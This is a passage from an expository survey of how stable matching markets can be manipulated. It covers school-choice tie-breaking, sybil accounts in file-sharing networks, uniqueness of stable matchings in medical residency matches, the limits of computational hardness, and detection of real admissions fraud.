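In the first year of the new system, about 3,000 students got no school they had chosen, a tenth as many as the year before. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues attribute much of the drop to letting students list more schools (now 12) and giving each student only one offer. The drop therefore doesn't measure how many hidden places came back into the system.

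### Fake accounts in file-sharing networks

Boehmer and colleagues also mention peer-to-peer networks such as BitTorrent, where users send each other pieces of files. Researchers have modelled these networks as Stable Roommates markets in which users rank one another by factors such as connection speed and shared interests. One person can join several times under different names, which is an Add action. Boehmer and colleagues present this as an exploitable weakness but do not cite an actual attack.

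A user could get a better partner by opening a second account. Suppose four users, a, b, c and d, each want one partner, and everybody prefers faster users. If a is the fastest and d the slowest, the stable matching is {ab, cd}. Now c opens a second account, x, which appears to be faster than all the others. Then x pairs with a, and b pairs with c, so c has b instead of d, and d has no partner. If x looked slower than d, the original pairs would stay the same and x would have no partner.

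An outsider in the Add model can only add agents from a given reserve. Someone who creates fake accounts can design them for the purpose, which makes the search much easier. But real users exchange data with several others at once, and nobody computes a matching for them, so the effect of a fake account is less certain than in the example.

### What an outsider has to know

The outsider in the model knows every preference list. That was nearly true in Professor X's group, and New York's schools once saw the lists of all their own applicants. This is much less true of a modern clearinghouse that keeps the lists secret. Where places depend on an exam, the ranking of candidates may be public, but their choices usually are not.

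The more indirect the interference, the more the outsider needs to know about the participants' preferences. Somebody who controls the top-ranked candidate's login can ignore the other preference lists, but an indirect plan can fail if one guess about those lists is wrong. In the three-by-three example market without m1, the outsider could match m3 with w2 by adding m1, who took w1 away from m3. If m1's first choice were w2 instead of w1, he would take w2 himself and m3 would stay with w1.

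### When there is only one stable matching

Constructive-Exists requires only that the chosen pair be in some stable matching, but a clearinghouse has to pick one, which may not include that pair. This difference disappears when only one stable matching exists.

In 1999, Alvin Roth and Elliott Peranson studied the American medical match, which assigns more than 20,000 doctors a year to their first hospital jobs. Using the lists that doctors and hospitals had submitted, they compared the matching when doctors propose with the matching when hospitals propose. Only about one doctor in a thousand got a different job. Leaving aside complications such as couples, these two matchings are the extremes of what stability allows, so nearly all the other doctors would get the same job in every stable matching. Short lists help explain this. In simulations where applicants listed only a few places, the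 difference between the two matchings shrank as the market grew.

Itai Ashlagi, Yash Kanoria and Jacob Leshno showed in 2017 that even when preference lists are long, almost everybody in a large random market has the same partner in every stable matching if one side outnumbers the other, even by one person. When there is one more man than women and the men propose, the procedure can't stop until some man has been refused by every woman. The women therefore get many more proposals than in a market with equal numbers, and end up with about the same partners as if they had done the proposing.

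So in a large market, if an outsider gets a pair into some stable matching, the clearinghouse will usually match that pair. This is not guaranteed, because these findings describe markets that nobody has tampered with, and the outsider's changes may create a second stable matching. An outsider who knows the lists can easily check the result by running the clearinghouse's procedure on the changed lists.

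The same findings suggest that making a matching the only stable one often takes few changes beyond those that make it stable. However, they apply to preference lists without ties, and many schools give thousands of applicants the same priority.

### Breaking ties

Deferred acceptance needs rankings without ties, so an organiser has to decide the order of applicants whom a school ranks equally. New York's organisers had to choose between a separate lottery at each school and a single lottery for all schools.

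Suppose schools s1 and s2 have one place each and rank three students equally. Students a and c prefer s1, while b prefers s2. If each school holds its own lottery to break ties, s1 may get the order b, c, a and s2 the order a, b, c. First, a and c apply to s1, which keeps c, and b applies to s2. Then a applies to s2 and displaces b, who applies to s1 and displaces c. Now a is at s2 and b is at s1, although each would rather have the other's place and the schools rank them equally. If both schools used the order a, b, c instead, students a and b would each get their first choice.

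A single lottery can't always prevent such losses when schools also give some students higher priority. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues estimated from New York data that about 1,500 students, or 1.9%, could have been assigned to a school they preferred without harming any other student or making the matching unstable. Another 4,300 could have gained if stability were not required. But they proved that no procedure can improve on the single lottery in this way and still make it best for every student to rank schools honestly. In Boston, the possible gains were negligible.

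Whoever breaks ties can also influence the result without changing anybody's real preferences. In the example, whoever comes last in a single order gets no place, so the person who assigns the numbers decides who misses out. Favouring one student is easy, since a better number never hurts the student who has it. Arranging all the ties to match a chosen pair is NP-hard in general. Every matching that is stable with ties is also stable for some way of breaking them, so the problem is equivalent to deciding whether the pair is in any stable matching when agents may rank others equally. A public lottery held after the lists are submitted prevents the organiser from choosing how ties are broken.

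Organisers legitimately change schools' lists in other ways too. Some New York programmes had to give 16% of their places to strong readers, 68% to students in the middle and 16% to weak readers. The new system treated each group's places as a separate programme with its own list. Another rule guaranteed a place to students in the top 2% of the reading test, but only if they put the programme first. This gave those students a reason to list a safe school ahead of one they preferred, so a rule meant as a reward can distort the lists used for matching.

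### How much protection hardness gives

Getting one chosen pair matched is NP-hard for four of the five actions, but that hardness probably made no difference in the incidents above.

The people involved would have been satisfied with many different results, so they could choose the easiest. The Karnataka middlemen allegedly wanted places at sought-after colleges, no matter which students they displaced, and the jealous classmates only wanted others to do worse. The hardness proofs, however, are about obtaining one specific pair in a market constructed to make that difficult.

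Real prices also differ from those in the model. With a stolen password, rewriting a whole list is no riskier than swapping two names, and a corrupt employee may be able to supply many passwords. The penalties in the Chinese cases ranged from ten days' detention to 18 months in prison. Deposits add another cost, which Uttar Pradesh set in 2018 at 30,000 rupees for government medical colleges and 200,000 for private ones. A deposit may deter a candidate who wants to keep a spare place, but not a seller who expects to sell the place for more than the deposit.

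Gupta and Jain's result that unequal prices make these problems harder offers little reassurance, because it concerns finding a plan within a given budget in every possible market. Someone with a larger budget may not need a clever plan. With Reorder, a fast method finds a plan at most twice as large as necessary. With Swap, the obvious plan is to move the target pair to the top of each other's lists, which may only require persuading two people.

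Computational hardness matters more to a manipulator who can't influence the chosen pair or their rivals directly and has to work through newcomers. For Add, even an unlimited budget doesn't make the problem easy. But the manipulator would also need to know how each newcomer affects everyone else, so secret preference lists are probably a greater obstacle than the computation. Hardness doesn't protect somebody who wants to keep a matching stable. In the artificial markets of Boehmer and Boehmer, one well-chosen swap could make almost every stable matching unstable.

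Ordinary checks helped expose the real cases. The students in Sichuan saw that their choices had been changed, and the authority in Karnataka followed up on people who didn't arrive and on choices submitted from the same internet addresses. An organiser can make such checks more useful by asking applicants to confirm their final lists while there is still time to correct them.

Boehmer and colleagues advise particular caution where a fast algorithm exists and the action is easy to carry out. The clearest example is deleting agents to get one particular pair matched. An official who decides which late or incomplete applications to reject could quickly work out which rejections would get a favoured applicant into a particular college, and each rejection might look routine.
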